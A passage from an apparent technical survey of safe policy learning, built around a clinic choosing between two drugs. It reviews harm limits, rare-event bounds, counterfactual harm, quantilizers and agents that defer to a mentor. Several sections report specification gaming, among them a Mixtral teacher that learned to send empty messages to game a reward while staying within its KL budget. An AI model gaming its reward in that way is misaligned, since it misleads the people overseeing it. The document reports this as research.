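The usual method starts with the most aggressive setting and takes the first one that passes, which may pass only because its estimated loss is low by chance. Prinster and colleagues start with the most cautious setting and stop at the first failure. They show with a counterexample that this does not guarantee an expected loss of at most α. In the counterexample, there are three equally likely loss patterns. Whichever two appear in the data, the third has its maximum loss at the setting that looks acceptable, and the expected loss is 1.5α.

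They therefore also require that small changes in the data and in the cap have small effects. For the cap, half of this holds automatically: doubling β can at most double or halve the probability of any action. The other half is stability. Let ε be the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record replaces another, and let B be the largest possible loss. Then

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

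The extra term matters when harm is rare, because a single bleed can then change the cap a lot. In the log of 4,000 patients, removing one bleed on B would raise the cap from 0.40 to 0.50. The extra term there is roughly 0.3 percentage points, so the theorem bounds the expected bleeding rate at about 1.8% instead of 1.5%. With 1,000 patients, the term is about one point, and the resulting bound of 2.5% is higher than the bleeding rate from giving everyone B.

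The theorem also assumes that losses are bounded, that the mix of cases stays the same, and that the weights are exact. After several policy updates, computing the exact weights would require summing over every possible order of the past records. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by treating all the old policies as one mixture.

### An average over logs

The theorem bounds the expected loss, averaged over both the logs a clinic might have drawn and its patients, whereas a Seldonian guarantee bounds how often the algorithm returns a policy that breaks the limit. The two can lead to very different decisions from the same data.

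If many clinics each drew their own 4,000 patients and used conformal policy control with α = 1.5%, about 40% would get a policy whose true bleeding rate is above 1.5%. The lower rates at the other clinics would offset the excess. A t-test at 95% confidence is much stricter. On the log with the usual proportions, it would let the clinic give B to about 21% of patients, barely more than the clinicians do, compared with 45% under conformal policy control.

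Neither guarantee is always stronger than the other. A limit of 5% on expected harm lets half the clinics have a harm rate of 10% if the other half have none. A limit of 5% with 95% confidence rules that out, but it places no limit on harm in the remaining 5% of clinics. If every patient there were harmed, the average over all clinics could reach 9.75%.

A user can turn a limit on expected harm into a confidence statement by setting a much stricter limit. Because harm is never negative, the true harm rate exceeds 20 times the expected limit in at most 5% of logs. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the clinic would have to set α to 0.25% and have a safe policy that already meets that limit.

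That last requirement restricts the method considerably. The clinicians' true bleeding rate is 1.2%, so their policy can't serve as the safe policy for a limit of 1.1%. Conformal policy control would not help even if the new policy were "nearly always A", which does meet the limit, because the search starts at the clinicians' policy, which will usually fail, and stops there. Shielded SPIBB can improve on a dangerous baseline if the log shows which actions are safer. Prinster and colleagues argue that their assumption is weaker than it looks, because any policy qualifies if the user accepts its level of risk and sets α accordingly. The user then can't set a limit below the risk of the safest policy they already have.

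They see the handling of unsafe policies as the main difference between their method and Seldonian algorithms. A Seldonian algorithm rejects an unsafe policy, while theirs moves it toward the old policy until it is acceptable. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because Thomas and colleagues' 2015 algorithm already tested mixtures of the old and new policies.

### Medical answers, data selection and sequence design

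Prinster and colleagues' first experiment used the new search to set a confidence cutoff for claims rather than to cap a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered several thousand medical questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. The program deleted claims with confidence scores below the cutoff, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. For each of 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, the average loss over 25 random splits of the data stayed at or below the limit. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative, Learn Then Test, deleted more claims partly because it gives a high-probability guarantee. A claim counted as false if GPT-3.5-Turbo found no support for it in a reference answer, so the results depend on the reliability of that check.

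The second experiment did cap a policy. A program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It started with 48 records and selected ten more, preferring those it was least sure about. The researchers had marked many unusual records as off limits, so this preference led it to choose forbidden ones. With the limit set at 20%, conformal policy control kept the rate of forbidden choices at that level while prediction errors fell. In some cases, the errors were lower than without a limit.

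The third experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Some pairs of neighboring symbols made a sequence unusable, just as some proteins can't be produced in a laboratory. Without control, the share of unusable proposals rose to more than 80% over 20 rounds of training. With control, the share followed the limit the user set. Limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no control, probably because fewer attempts were wasted.

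In another test, on a two-dimensional search problem, the method stayed well below a 40% limit at all three search settings, while a standard constrained method exceeded the limit every time.

These results show that the cap works as intended when violations are common and do little harm. A limit of 60% is reasonable for failed laboratory attempts but not for bleeding. The researchers constructed the constraints in all three policy experiments themselves, and none of the policies treated a patient. The smallest limit for a capped policy was 20%, so the experiments don't test the rare harms for which the stability term is large.

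### Aiming at a limit without certifying it

A larger group of offline methods also takes a limit on harm from the user but gives no assurance that the returned policy meets it. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) subtracts λ × cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training. Its theorem shows that, with enough rounds and a good enough offline learner, the average of all the policies from training approaches the best trade-off between reward and cost, but it doesn't give a probability that the cost is within the limit. The tested version also departs from the theorem by returning only the last policy, after incomplete training and without an off-policy estimate of its cost.

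They compared nine methods on eight simulated robot tasks with a strict cost limit, using three training runs per task and 20 test episodes per run. Only their method kept its average cost within the limit on all eight tasks. BEAR-Lag exceeded the limit more than tenfold on six. A program that imitated only the recorded episodes within the limit still exceeded it on seven.

An average over three runs can hide a failure. In a task with a simulated drone, Chemingui and colleagues report an average cost of 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, this is possible only if one run had about twice the permitted cost and the other two had almost none. A user who trained the policy once could have got the bad run, and nothing in the log would have revealed it.

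Keswani and colleagues' FOCAL resembles a shield without margins. A neural network estimates whether a violation is still avoidable from each state. Training raises the return in states where a violation is avoidable and reduces the expected violation in the others. In use, the policy samples actions more conservatively when the network indicates that a violation is near. They report that FOCAL met the cost limits on every task they evaluated. Their theory covers the variance of the training updates and how far the training target can move from the recorded action. No confidence bound accounts for states that the network wrongly classifies as safe, whereas the shield's margins widen when data are scarce.

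## Rare harms, uneven harms and harm to individuals

A limit on average harm still allows results that many people would object to. The new policy may cause a disaster too rare to appear in the log, or concentrate the harm on a few patients. It may also cure some patients but not others whom the old policy would have cured.

### Harms too rare to appear in the log

Suppose drug B occasionally causes liver failure, but none of the 200 patients on B in the clinic's first log had it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on p is roughly 3/n. For 200 patients, the bound is 1.5%, or about one patient in 67.

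To show that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, the clinic needs about 150,000 patients on B with no cases. Its clinicians give B to one patient in five, so the log would need 750,000 records, which would take 750 years to collect at 1,000 patients a year. If the policy gives B at two visits in a row, only one patient in 25 will have received B both times, and the log would need 3.75 million records.

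Even a drug that is safer than required will usually fail. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no cases in 150,000 patients is only 22%. A single case raises the number of patients needed on B to about 237,000.

With no events, the t-test instead puts the upper bound at zero, because the average harm and its standard deviation are both zero. This happens whether the log has 150,000 patients on B or ten. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling can't add events that the log doesn't contain. If B causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, about 82% of logs with 200 patients on B will have no cases. Both methods will then put the upper bound at zero, so they are wrong at least that often, instead of 5% of the time.

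Comparing the new policy with the baseline doesn't solve this. Suppose a harm affects 0.5% of patients on A and 1% on B. In logs of 1,000 patients, "always B" passes the t-test for no increase in harm about 10% of the time, twice the permitted rate. Nearly all of these errors come from logs with no harms on B. Each harm on B would have added 4 to the total, so without any, both the estimate and its standard error are too low.

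Thomas and colleagues allow t-tests in their Seldonian framework and call the assumption behind them reasonable but false. When a log has only a handful of events, the assumption isn't reasonable either. Their alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the same kind of margin as the shield's formula, one that doesn't depend on how rare the events are. Certifying a rate of 1 in 50,000 that way would take about 3.7 billion patients on B. The concentration inequality from the 2015 test accounts for the low variance and needs about 2.2 million records. For one-step decisions like the clinic's, it is better to count the events among patients on B and compute an exact binomial bound, which gives the figure of 750,000.

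### The worst outcomes

Averages can also hide how bad the worst cases are. Suppose everyone on drug A spends three days in the hospital, while 95% of patients on drug B spend two days and the other 5% spend 22. The average stay is three days on both drugs. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) distinguishes the drugs by averaging only over the worst cases. For the worst 5% of patients, it is three days on A and 22 on B.

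Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution of returns under a new policy. Ordinary importance sampling averages each episode's weight times its return. They replace the return with a 1 if it is at or below some level x and a 0 otherwise:

F(x) = average over the log of [ w × 1(G ≤ x) ]

One method estimates the share of episodes with a return of x or less. It computes a confidence interval for this share at several levels of x, dividing δ among them. Since the share never falls as x rises, the intervals also bound it between those levels. Together they form a band that contains the entire true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. A user can then bound the average, the median or the CVaR by finding the distribution within the band that makes that measure worst. All these bounds hold at once, so the user can check several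 measures of the same policy without dividing δ again.

In a diabetes simulator, a recommendation problem and a gridworld, the estimates closely matched the true distributions. The bounds on the average were about as good as those from a method designed only for averages, and the bounds on the variance often needed a tenth as much data as a specialized method. Bounds on the CVaR and the variance took more data to tighten than bounds on the median. One reason is that a bound on the worst 5% is useless if the band allows 5% of episodes to have the worst possible return. Bootstrap bounds were much tighter, but their coverage isn't guaranteed.

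The method has the usual limits of importance sampling. Chandak and colleagues used it only to evaluate given policies and left policy improvement to later work. But a clinic could already use the band to test the safety of a single candidate policy, for example by requiring that the worst 5% of stays be no longer than a fixed limit.

### Groups that do worse

A new policy can also improve the average by making one group better off and another worse off. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, measure this with the *average conditional risk*, the share of the population in groups that do worse on average than under the baseline. In their example, two policies have the same average benefit:

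| | Group 1 (half the population) | Group 2 (the other half) | Average | Average conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy I | 4 | −2 | 1 | 50% |
| Policy II | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the clinic, the policy that gives A to everyone with a past ulcer and B to everyone else has an average conditional risk of 25% for recovery, because a quarter of the patients have had an ulcer and their recovery rate falls from 77% to 75%. The risk would still be 25% if their rate fell to 40%, because it is the share of patients in groups that do worse, regardless of how much worse. It also depends on how the user defines the groups, and would be zero if the clinic counted all its patients as one group.

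Jia and colleagues use a Bayesian model to estimate the probability that a change makes each group worse off. They choose the policy with the highest expected benefit among those that keep the average of these probabilities at or below ε. Suppose a treatment has an estimated effect of 10 in one group (standard deviation 10) and 1 in another (standard deviation about 0.3). The probability of harm is 16% in the first group and 0.1% in the second. If the groups are equally large, treating both gives an average probability of harm of 8%. A limit of 5% would exclude the first group, although its expected gain is ten times the second group's.

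In simulations with 50 to 500 observations, a stricter limit reduced the true average conditional risk. A limit of around 5% also gave better average outcomes than no limit when data were scarce or noisy, because it kept the algorithm from acting on weak evidence.

Jia and colleagues applied the method to the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in the Vietnam War. The system combined 169 indicators into a security score from 1 to 5 for each region, and commanders used the scores to help choose targets for air strikes. An earlier study had found that the strikes were largely counterproductive, increasing insurgent activity. Jia and colleagues used data from late 1969 and outcomes from January 1970 to look for better scoring tables. With ε at 10%, the new tables generally rated regions as more secure, which would probably have meant fewer strikes. They also gave more weight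 to social and economic conditions and less to military ones.

These results depend heavily on the model. Like the pretrial flagging rule, the old system always gave the same inputs the same score, so the model relies on the assumption that effects vary smoothly between similar regions. The conclusions held under different assumptions about smoothness, but nobody could test the new tables.

The limit also applies to the average across groups, so under a 5% limit, a group with a tenth of the population could have nearly even odds of doing worse. Guaranteeing safety for each group separately takes far more data. If none of the 800 patients on B in the larger log had liver failure, the upper bound on its rate for the whole clinic is about 0.4%. For ten equal groups of 80, the bound is about 3.7% in each, or 6.4% if all ten bounds have to hold at once with 95% confidence.

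### Harm to the same person

A group can do better on average while some of its members do worse. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares each person's outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, such as no treatment. It defines harm as the expected loss relative to the default, counting only cases in which the default would have been better.

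Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, so no test on averages or on the distribution of outcomes can distinguish them. But half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so it harms 10% of patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 also saves more people who would have died untreated, 40% of all patients compared with 30% for treatment 1. The gain in survival always equals the share of patients saved minus the share harmed, which is 30 percentage points for both treatments.

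Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λ times the harm from the usual objective, where λ is a penalty the user sets. They tried this on a model of how patients respond to the drug aripiprazole, fitted to randomized trial data. Choosing a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. No trial can observe how the same person would respond to different doses, so these figures depend on the model's assumptions about those responses.

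The clinic has the same problem. Recovery rates of 75% on A and 85% on B are consistent with very different effects on individuals:

| Type of patient | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers on either drug | 75% | 60% |
| Recovers only on A | 0% | 15% |
| Recovers only on B | 10% | 25% |
| Recovers on neither | 15% | 0% |

In both columns, 75% of patients recover on A and 85% on B. The share who recover only on A could be anything from 0 to 15%. It can't be higher, because only 15% of patients stay ill on B. Each patient took only one drug, so the log would look the same in every case, and more records or a randomized trial wouldn't narrow this range. Since the clinicians already give B to a fifth of patients, switching everyone to B would harm between 0 and 12% of all patients and help between 8 and 20%.

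If the recovery rate is μ₀ under the old treatment and μ₁ under the new one, switching every patient to the new treatment harms a fraction of at least max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) and at most min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁). Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these limits are the best possible. The data determine the exact fraction only if, for nearly every kind of patient whose treatment changes, the outcome of at least one of the two treatments is certain.

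Information about patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of the clinic's patients recover 90% of the time on A and 80% on B, while the other half recover 60% of the time on A and 90% on B. The overall rates are still 75% and 85%. But at least 10% of the first half must recover only on A, so switching everyone to B would harm at least 5% of all patients. The upper limit is still 15% here, though other groupings could lower it.

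Kallus applied the bounds to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public job counseling or private job counseling. Switching from private to public counseling slightly increased the average chance of finding work within six months. The lower bound on harm was zero without information about the participants, but with that information even the lower confidence limit was above zero. The switch must therefore have left some people unemployed who would otherwise have found work, although the method can't identify them. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counseling.

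When the baseline is a person's judgment, harm can mean causing an error in a case the person would have gotten right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses this definition for systems that help experts make predictions. Its method searches for settings that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses.

### Should a policy be allowed to harm anyone?

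The case for forbidding individual harm starts from medical ethics. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because a death from treatment is morally different from a death from disease. They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on observed outcomes will choose a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment. The proof doesn't show that such changes are likely.

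However, a rule against any individual harm would stop almost all improvement. By Kallus's bounds, the clinic could prove that switching to B harms nobody only if B cured everyone or A cured no one. Under such a rule, it would have to keep the clinicians' policy forever, even if B harms nobody. If B harms as many patients as the bounds allow, keeping the old policy protects 12% of patients but leaves uncured another 20% whom B would have cured.

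*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes this objection more generally. When the outcome is death, giving extra weight to counterfactual harm usually leads to a policy under which more people die. The paper cites the statisticians Dawid and Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) replies to critics of that article and argues that people who accept or reject counterfactual definitions of harm will make the same decisions in uncontroversial cases. The disagreement matters in cases like the clinic's, where the new drug is better on average but might be worse for some patients.

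The result also depends on which policy came first. If B were the standard treatment, switching everyone to A would harm between 10% and 25% of patients. When A is the default, keeping it leaves the same patients worse off than they would be on B, but this doesn't count as harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead compares a person's outcome with a default level of well-being. By that standard, keeping a patient on A can also be harmful.

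Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, discuss a much-debated example in which a treatment reduces the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. The treatment harms no women, but it saves 49% of men and kills 21%. They find it very hard to say whether men should get the treatment, though they think it uncontroversial that women should get it first if there isn't enough for everyone. They consider it unrealistic to demand that a policy for a whole population harm nobody, and propose limiting the harm instead.

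Limiting possible harm seems better than banning it outright. A ban protects people from changes but not from the failings of the current policy, while a limit makes the user decide how much possible harm is acceptable for a given gain. The limit has to apply to the worst case because the user can't determine the actual harm from the data.

### Limiting the share of people harmed

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, ensure that the probability of treating someone whom the treatment would harm is at most α. In its simplest form, their method uses one part of the log to train a model that predicts each patient's chance of recovery on B. For a new patient, it then looks at the patients on B in the rest of the log and computes

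p = (1 + number who stayed ill and looked at least as promising) / (1 + number on B)

The new patient gets B only if p is at most α. Suppose α is 10% and the second part of the log has 200 patients on B, 30 of whom stayed ill. If 11 of those 30 had looked at least as promising as the new patient, p is 12/201, or about 6%, and she gets B. If 25 of them had, p is 26/201, or about 13%, and she gets A.

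The guarantee holds because this rule gives B only to patients who look promising enough to pass a cutoff, and few people both passed it and stayed ill. At most 10% of new patients will therefore get B and stay ill, and that group includes anyone harmed by B. With a poor model, fewer of the right patients get B, but the guarantee still holds. The full method also uses the patients on A, since B can harm only someone who would have recovered on A. For each kind of patient, it uses whichever group gives the lower limit on harm.

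The guarantee holds on average over possible logs, like the one for conformal policy control, so some clinics will exceed the limit. It also limits harm as a share of all patients, rather than of those who get the new treatment. If 20% of patients get B, a limit of 10% allows B to harm half of them. Giving B to a random 10% of patients would satisfy the limit even if B harmed all of them.

Jin and Egami tested the method in simulations with 500 to 2,000 records, in which the number of people harmed was as large as the recovery rates allowed. With α = 10%, the method kept the harm rate close to the limit in all four settings, while three other methods far exceeded it. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because one of those methods doesn't try to limit harm, and another assumes that people who do well on one treatment tend to do well on the other, which was false in these simulations. When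 the researchers had to estimate the treatment probabilities, their method sometimes exceeded the limit, but only if its treatment and outcome models were both wrong.

Jin and Egami also used the method to decide who should have a conversation with ChatGPT aimed at weakening belief in conspiracy theories. In an earlier experiment, such conversations had reduced these beliefs by 20% on average. They report tight control of the harm rate, but that claim rests on the theorem rather than on a count of people whose beliefs grew stronger, because nobody can observe individual harm in real data.

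Scauda and colleagues start from an existing policy, which may be random and may include more than two treatments. They look for the change that gives the largest average gain while keeping worst-case harm below a limit. For outcomes such as recovery, the solution is to rank groups of patients by gain divided by worst-case harm, then move them to their best treatment in that order until they reach the limit. In one of their examples, switching treatments would raise the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains 50 percentage points and the second gains 40, but the switch could harm up to 15% of the first group and only 5% of the second. The ratio of gain to worst-case harm is therefore about 3.3 for the first group and 8 for the second, so the second group is switched first.

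Scauda and colleagues applied the harm-based ranking to 987 patients from I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial with ten treatment arms. It differed substantially from a ranking by average benefit, but the data were too limited to establish either ranking reliably. In simulations with the trial's sample sizes, only about half of the groups that belonged in the top three or top six were ranked there. They present the analysis as an illustration, not as clinical advice.

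In the clinic, moving patients from A to B could harm up to 15% of those moved, if the recorded rates are exact. Limiting possible harm to 3% of all patients would let the clinic move 20% of them, which would double the share on B to 40% and raise the recovery rate from 77% to 79%. Moving everyone would raise it to 85%, but the limit rules that out even if B harms nobody. As Scauda and colleagues point out, the limit applies only to the total, so it doesn't protect every person or group. The patients harmed could all be people with a past ulcer.

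## Harms that nobody recorded

Every constraint so far requires someone to name the harm, and most also require a record of it. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't address undesirable behavior that the user never considered. Suppose drug B slowly damages patients' hearing, but the clinic's log doesn't record hearing. A policy that gives B to more patients than the clinicians do could pass every test on recovery and bleeding and still cause far more hearing loss.

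### Why no improvement is safe for every harm

Every policy that improves on the baseline is worse on some conceivable harm. Here an "outcome" is everything that happens to a patient, including the treatment. A policy with a higher expected return must have a different distribution of outcomes. Because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, at least one outcome must be more likely under the new policy. If we define a harm that is 1 when this outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, the new policy causes more of that harm than the baseline does. The same argument applies to any policy that behaves differently from the baseline.

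A new policy can make recovery more likely and still cause harm, because it also gives some drug to some patients more often, and that drug could have a side effect that nobody has noticed. In the earlier example, giving A to patients with a past ulcer and B to everyone else increased recovery and reduced bleeding. It also raises the share of patients on B from 20% to 75%, so it would cause more hearing loss if B damages hearing.

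Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows how large the hidden loss can be. Carey adds a hidden reward to the stated one and assumes only that demonstrators do the task acceptably well on average. If hidden benefits and costs can both be arbitrarily large, any strategy other than the demonstrators' own can do arbitrarily badly. In the clinic, suppose B has a hidden cost of x and A has a hidden benefit of x/4. These cancel out under the clinicians' policy, because 0.8 × x/4 = 0.2x. If the share on B rises by one percentage point, the average hidden loss is 0.0125x, which has no limit if x has none. If the share on B falls by one point instead, the loss is the same when B has a hidden benefit of x and A has a hidden cost of x/4.

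A finite list of harms is easier to handle because the clinic can record and test for each one, as it did for bleeding.

### Limiting how much any harm can grow

A weaker guarantee does cover unrecorded harms. Suppose the new policy makes no outcome more than β times as likely as the baseline does. Then for any harm h that is never negative,

E_new[h] = Σ P_new × h

≤ Σ β × P_b × h = β × E_b[h]

where the sums cover all possible outcomes. The average harm is therefore at most β times the baseline's. Here β is simply the largest possible importance weight, so the user can calculate it without knowing what the harm is. Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control tunes a cap of this kind, using a recorded loss.

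For "always B", β is 5. If the clinicians' true bleeding rate is 1.2%, the rate under this policy can't exceed 6%. Hearing loss can be at most five times as common as it is under the clinicians. A harm that only B causes would reach this limit exactly. Guaranteeing that no harm increases would require a β of 1, which again leaves only the baseline.

The clinic can't predict the amount of harm from the bound alone, because that also depends on the baseline's own rate. To use the bound to show that liver failure affects fewer than 1 in 50,000 patients under "always B", the clinic would have to show that it affects fewer than 1 in 250,000 under the clinicians. That takes about 750,000 patients without a case, as many as the direct test required. The bound is more useful when long experience suggests that the baseline's unrecorded harms are tolerable and the user can accept a few times as much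 harm.

When the baseline is a person, β also has to account for what that person noticed. In the earlier example with unrecorded severity, the clinicians gave B in only 5% of mild cases. "Always B" seems to have a β of 5, but it would make a side effect that occurs only in mild cases treated with B 20 times as common.

Long episodes also cause a problem, because the weights multiply across visits. To keep β at 2 over ten visits, a policy that treats every visit alike could raise the share on B only from 20% to 21.4%.

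### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, published a decision rule for choosing actions under a given β. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the baseline's actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. This makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the baseline's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. A quantilizer has the highest expected reward possible under its cap because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows before it uses any others.

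In the clinic, B has the higher recovery rate. Prescriptions for B make up 20% of the clinicians' choices, so for q = 0.5, the best half contains all of these, plus enough prescriptions for A to make up the other 30%. Choosing from this half therefore gives B to 40% of patients.

| q | Limit on any harm, relative to the baseline | Patients on B | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times | 20% | 77% |
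| 0.5 | 2 times | 40% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 4 times | 80% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 100% | 85% |

Here, each increase of 1 in the multiplier adds two percentage points to the recovery rate. With many possible treatments, the gain from each increase usually shrinks. If the treatments' expected rewards are normally distributed under the baseline, the best 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the best 1% average 2.67, and the best 0.1% average 3.37, so each tenfold increase in possible harm brings a smaller gain.

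Choosing q therefore requires a guess about how much hidden harm the baseline causes. If its average hidden cost is k and there are no hidden benefits, Taylor's guarantee, as Carey restates it, is

true performance ≥ (quantilizer's expected stated reward) − k/q

Let k be the unrecorded harm per 100 patients under the clinicians' policy, measured in recoveries. "Always B" then guarantees a value of at least 85 − 5k, compared with 77 − k for the clinicians, so its guarantee is better only if k is less than 2.

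### When even the baseline's rare actions are disastrous

A quantilizer can turn a rare mistake into a common one. Suppose the clinicians give one patient in 1,000 an experimental drug that appears to have the highest recovery rate but eventually kills everyone who takes it. A 0.01-quantilizer would give it to 10% of patients, and a 0.001-quantilizer would give it to everyone. The expected harm stays within the guaranteed multiple of the baseline's, but that guarantee does little to protect the patients. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, similarly criticizes methods that keep a policy close to a safe one for measuring distance in a way that has nothing to do with risk.

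Quantilizing can also fail when the baseline does well overall only because large hidden benefits from some actions offset large hidden harms from others. A quantilizer can multiply the harms while losing the benefits. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit but hidden harms do not. If harms are limited and benefits aren't, either copying the demonstrators or maximizing the stated reward gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only copying has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this last case as the realistic one for fully general, autonomous tasks, where ordinary actions can have enormous effects later.

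Repeated use is risky too. Suppose B damages the kidneys only in patients who get it at ten visits in a row. If the clinic applies a 0.5-quantilizer separately at each visit, and this doubles the chance of getting B each time, kidney damage becomes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as common. Quantilizing whole courses of treatment would at most double the rate of kidney damage, but would usually improve recovery less.

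Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the stated reward differed from the real goal. In Hopper, for example, the real goal was for a simulated one-legged robot to move forward without falling, but the stated reward measured only how far it leaned forward. In all three games, agents trained to maximize the stated reward did poorly at the real goal, and quantilizers did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the highest-ranked human runs, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in copying.

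### Staying close to an imperfect copy

If the cap is based on an imperfect imitation of the clinicians, it can allow actions they would never take. Suppose the clinicians would never prescribe a drug D, but the log doesn't contain enough data to rule it out, so a program trained to imitate them gives D a probability of 0.1%. A policy capped at ten times the program's probabilities can then give D to 1% of patients. A cap of β times the clinicians' own probabilities would forbid D for any finite β. The program may still be a good imitation, because it almost never prescribes D. The problem arises when another algorithm searches for actions with a high reward and finds D among those with a nonzero probability under the program.

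*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem for policies that must stay close to a learned imitation. They measure closeness by the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the probability ratio and doesn't limit the largest ratio. They prove that for an ideal Bayesian imitator, even a fairly small KL budget can let a policy earn nearly the maximum reward after something unprecedented but easy to describe happens. This is true even if the people being imitated would never behave that way. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because new situations of this kind keep arising.

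Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model. A trained copy played a teacher, the original model played a student, and the reward was higher when the student's replies were more positive. The teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student often responded with silence, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. This policy counted as close to the original model because it stayed within a KL budget of 10, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Yet the researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a hesitant student with silence. They did not measure this, and the experiment used only seven training runs, one of which they discarded. But it shows how a policy can use most of its KL budget switching to a strange behavior, then continue that behavior with almost no further increase in KL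 divergence.

### An agent that leaves new risks to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, take a different approach to harms that nobody has named. Their idealized agent learns while it acts and can leave any decision to a *mentor*, who may be a person. It has a set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it considers only the most probable models, enough to cover a fixed share L of its belief, such as 95%. It chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. If that lowest reward is zero for every plan, the mentor decides. The mentor also sometimes decides in other cases, more often when the mentor could earn much more according to the agent's models.

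Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. For any event E that a program of limited complexity can check, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − L) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model, which matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The number c is this model's initial probability divided by w. As long as E hasn't happened, both models fit the agent's experience equally well, so experience can't rule the second one out. If L is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan or leaves the decision to the mentor.

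Nobody has to define E or recognize it when it happens, but the approach requires extreme pessimism. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, limiting the risk to 5% requires an L of 99.99995%. Events that are harder to describe generally have a smaller c and require an even higher L, so no single setting gives a useful bound for every event.

The theorem also protects only against first occurrences. If even one of the clinicians' patients has had liver failure, the theorem does not prevent the agent from causing many more cases. The likelihood-ratio bound does limit such increases if β is small.

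Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the agent behaves differently from its mentor. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. At any level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer will eventually be 99% sure that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all. This is compatible with the theorem because the agent can bring an event close to happening without causing it. Here, the mentor may make the choice that finally convinces the observer.

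### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the long run, the agent's expected future reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same point, while the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes. The results also require that

- the agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's true policy;
- every reward is above some fixed positive minimum;
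- the agent can compute the worst case over all the models it considers.

The last condition makes the agent impractical unless its set of models is very simple. The safety result is also only as good as the mentor, who can still cause the disaster. And the agent needs someone available while it learns, so a clinic couldn't get this guarantee from its log alone.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that reward guarantees of this kind ignore the damage from earlier errors. If an agent makes a mistake after which every action earns a low reward forever, it still satisfies the guarantee, because from then on it does as well as the mentor could in its position. A fair comparison would start both from the same state before the mistake.

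Their own algorithm meets this stricter standard. It queries the mentor for an action in unfamiliar states, and both its average loss relative to the mentor and its query rate go to zero. It learns from the mentor's actions, so it doesn't need a record of harm. However, it assumes that what is right in one state is nearly right in similar ones, so, like SPIBB's pseudo-counts, it depends on a good measure of similarity. It can also be very slow to improve. With ten-dimensional states, halving the guaranteed average loss takes about four million times as many steps.

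### Asking for help in later work

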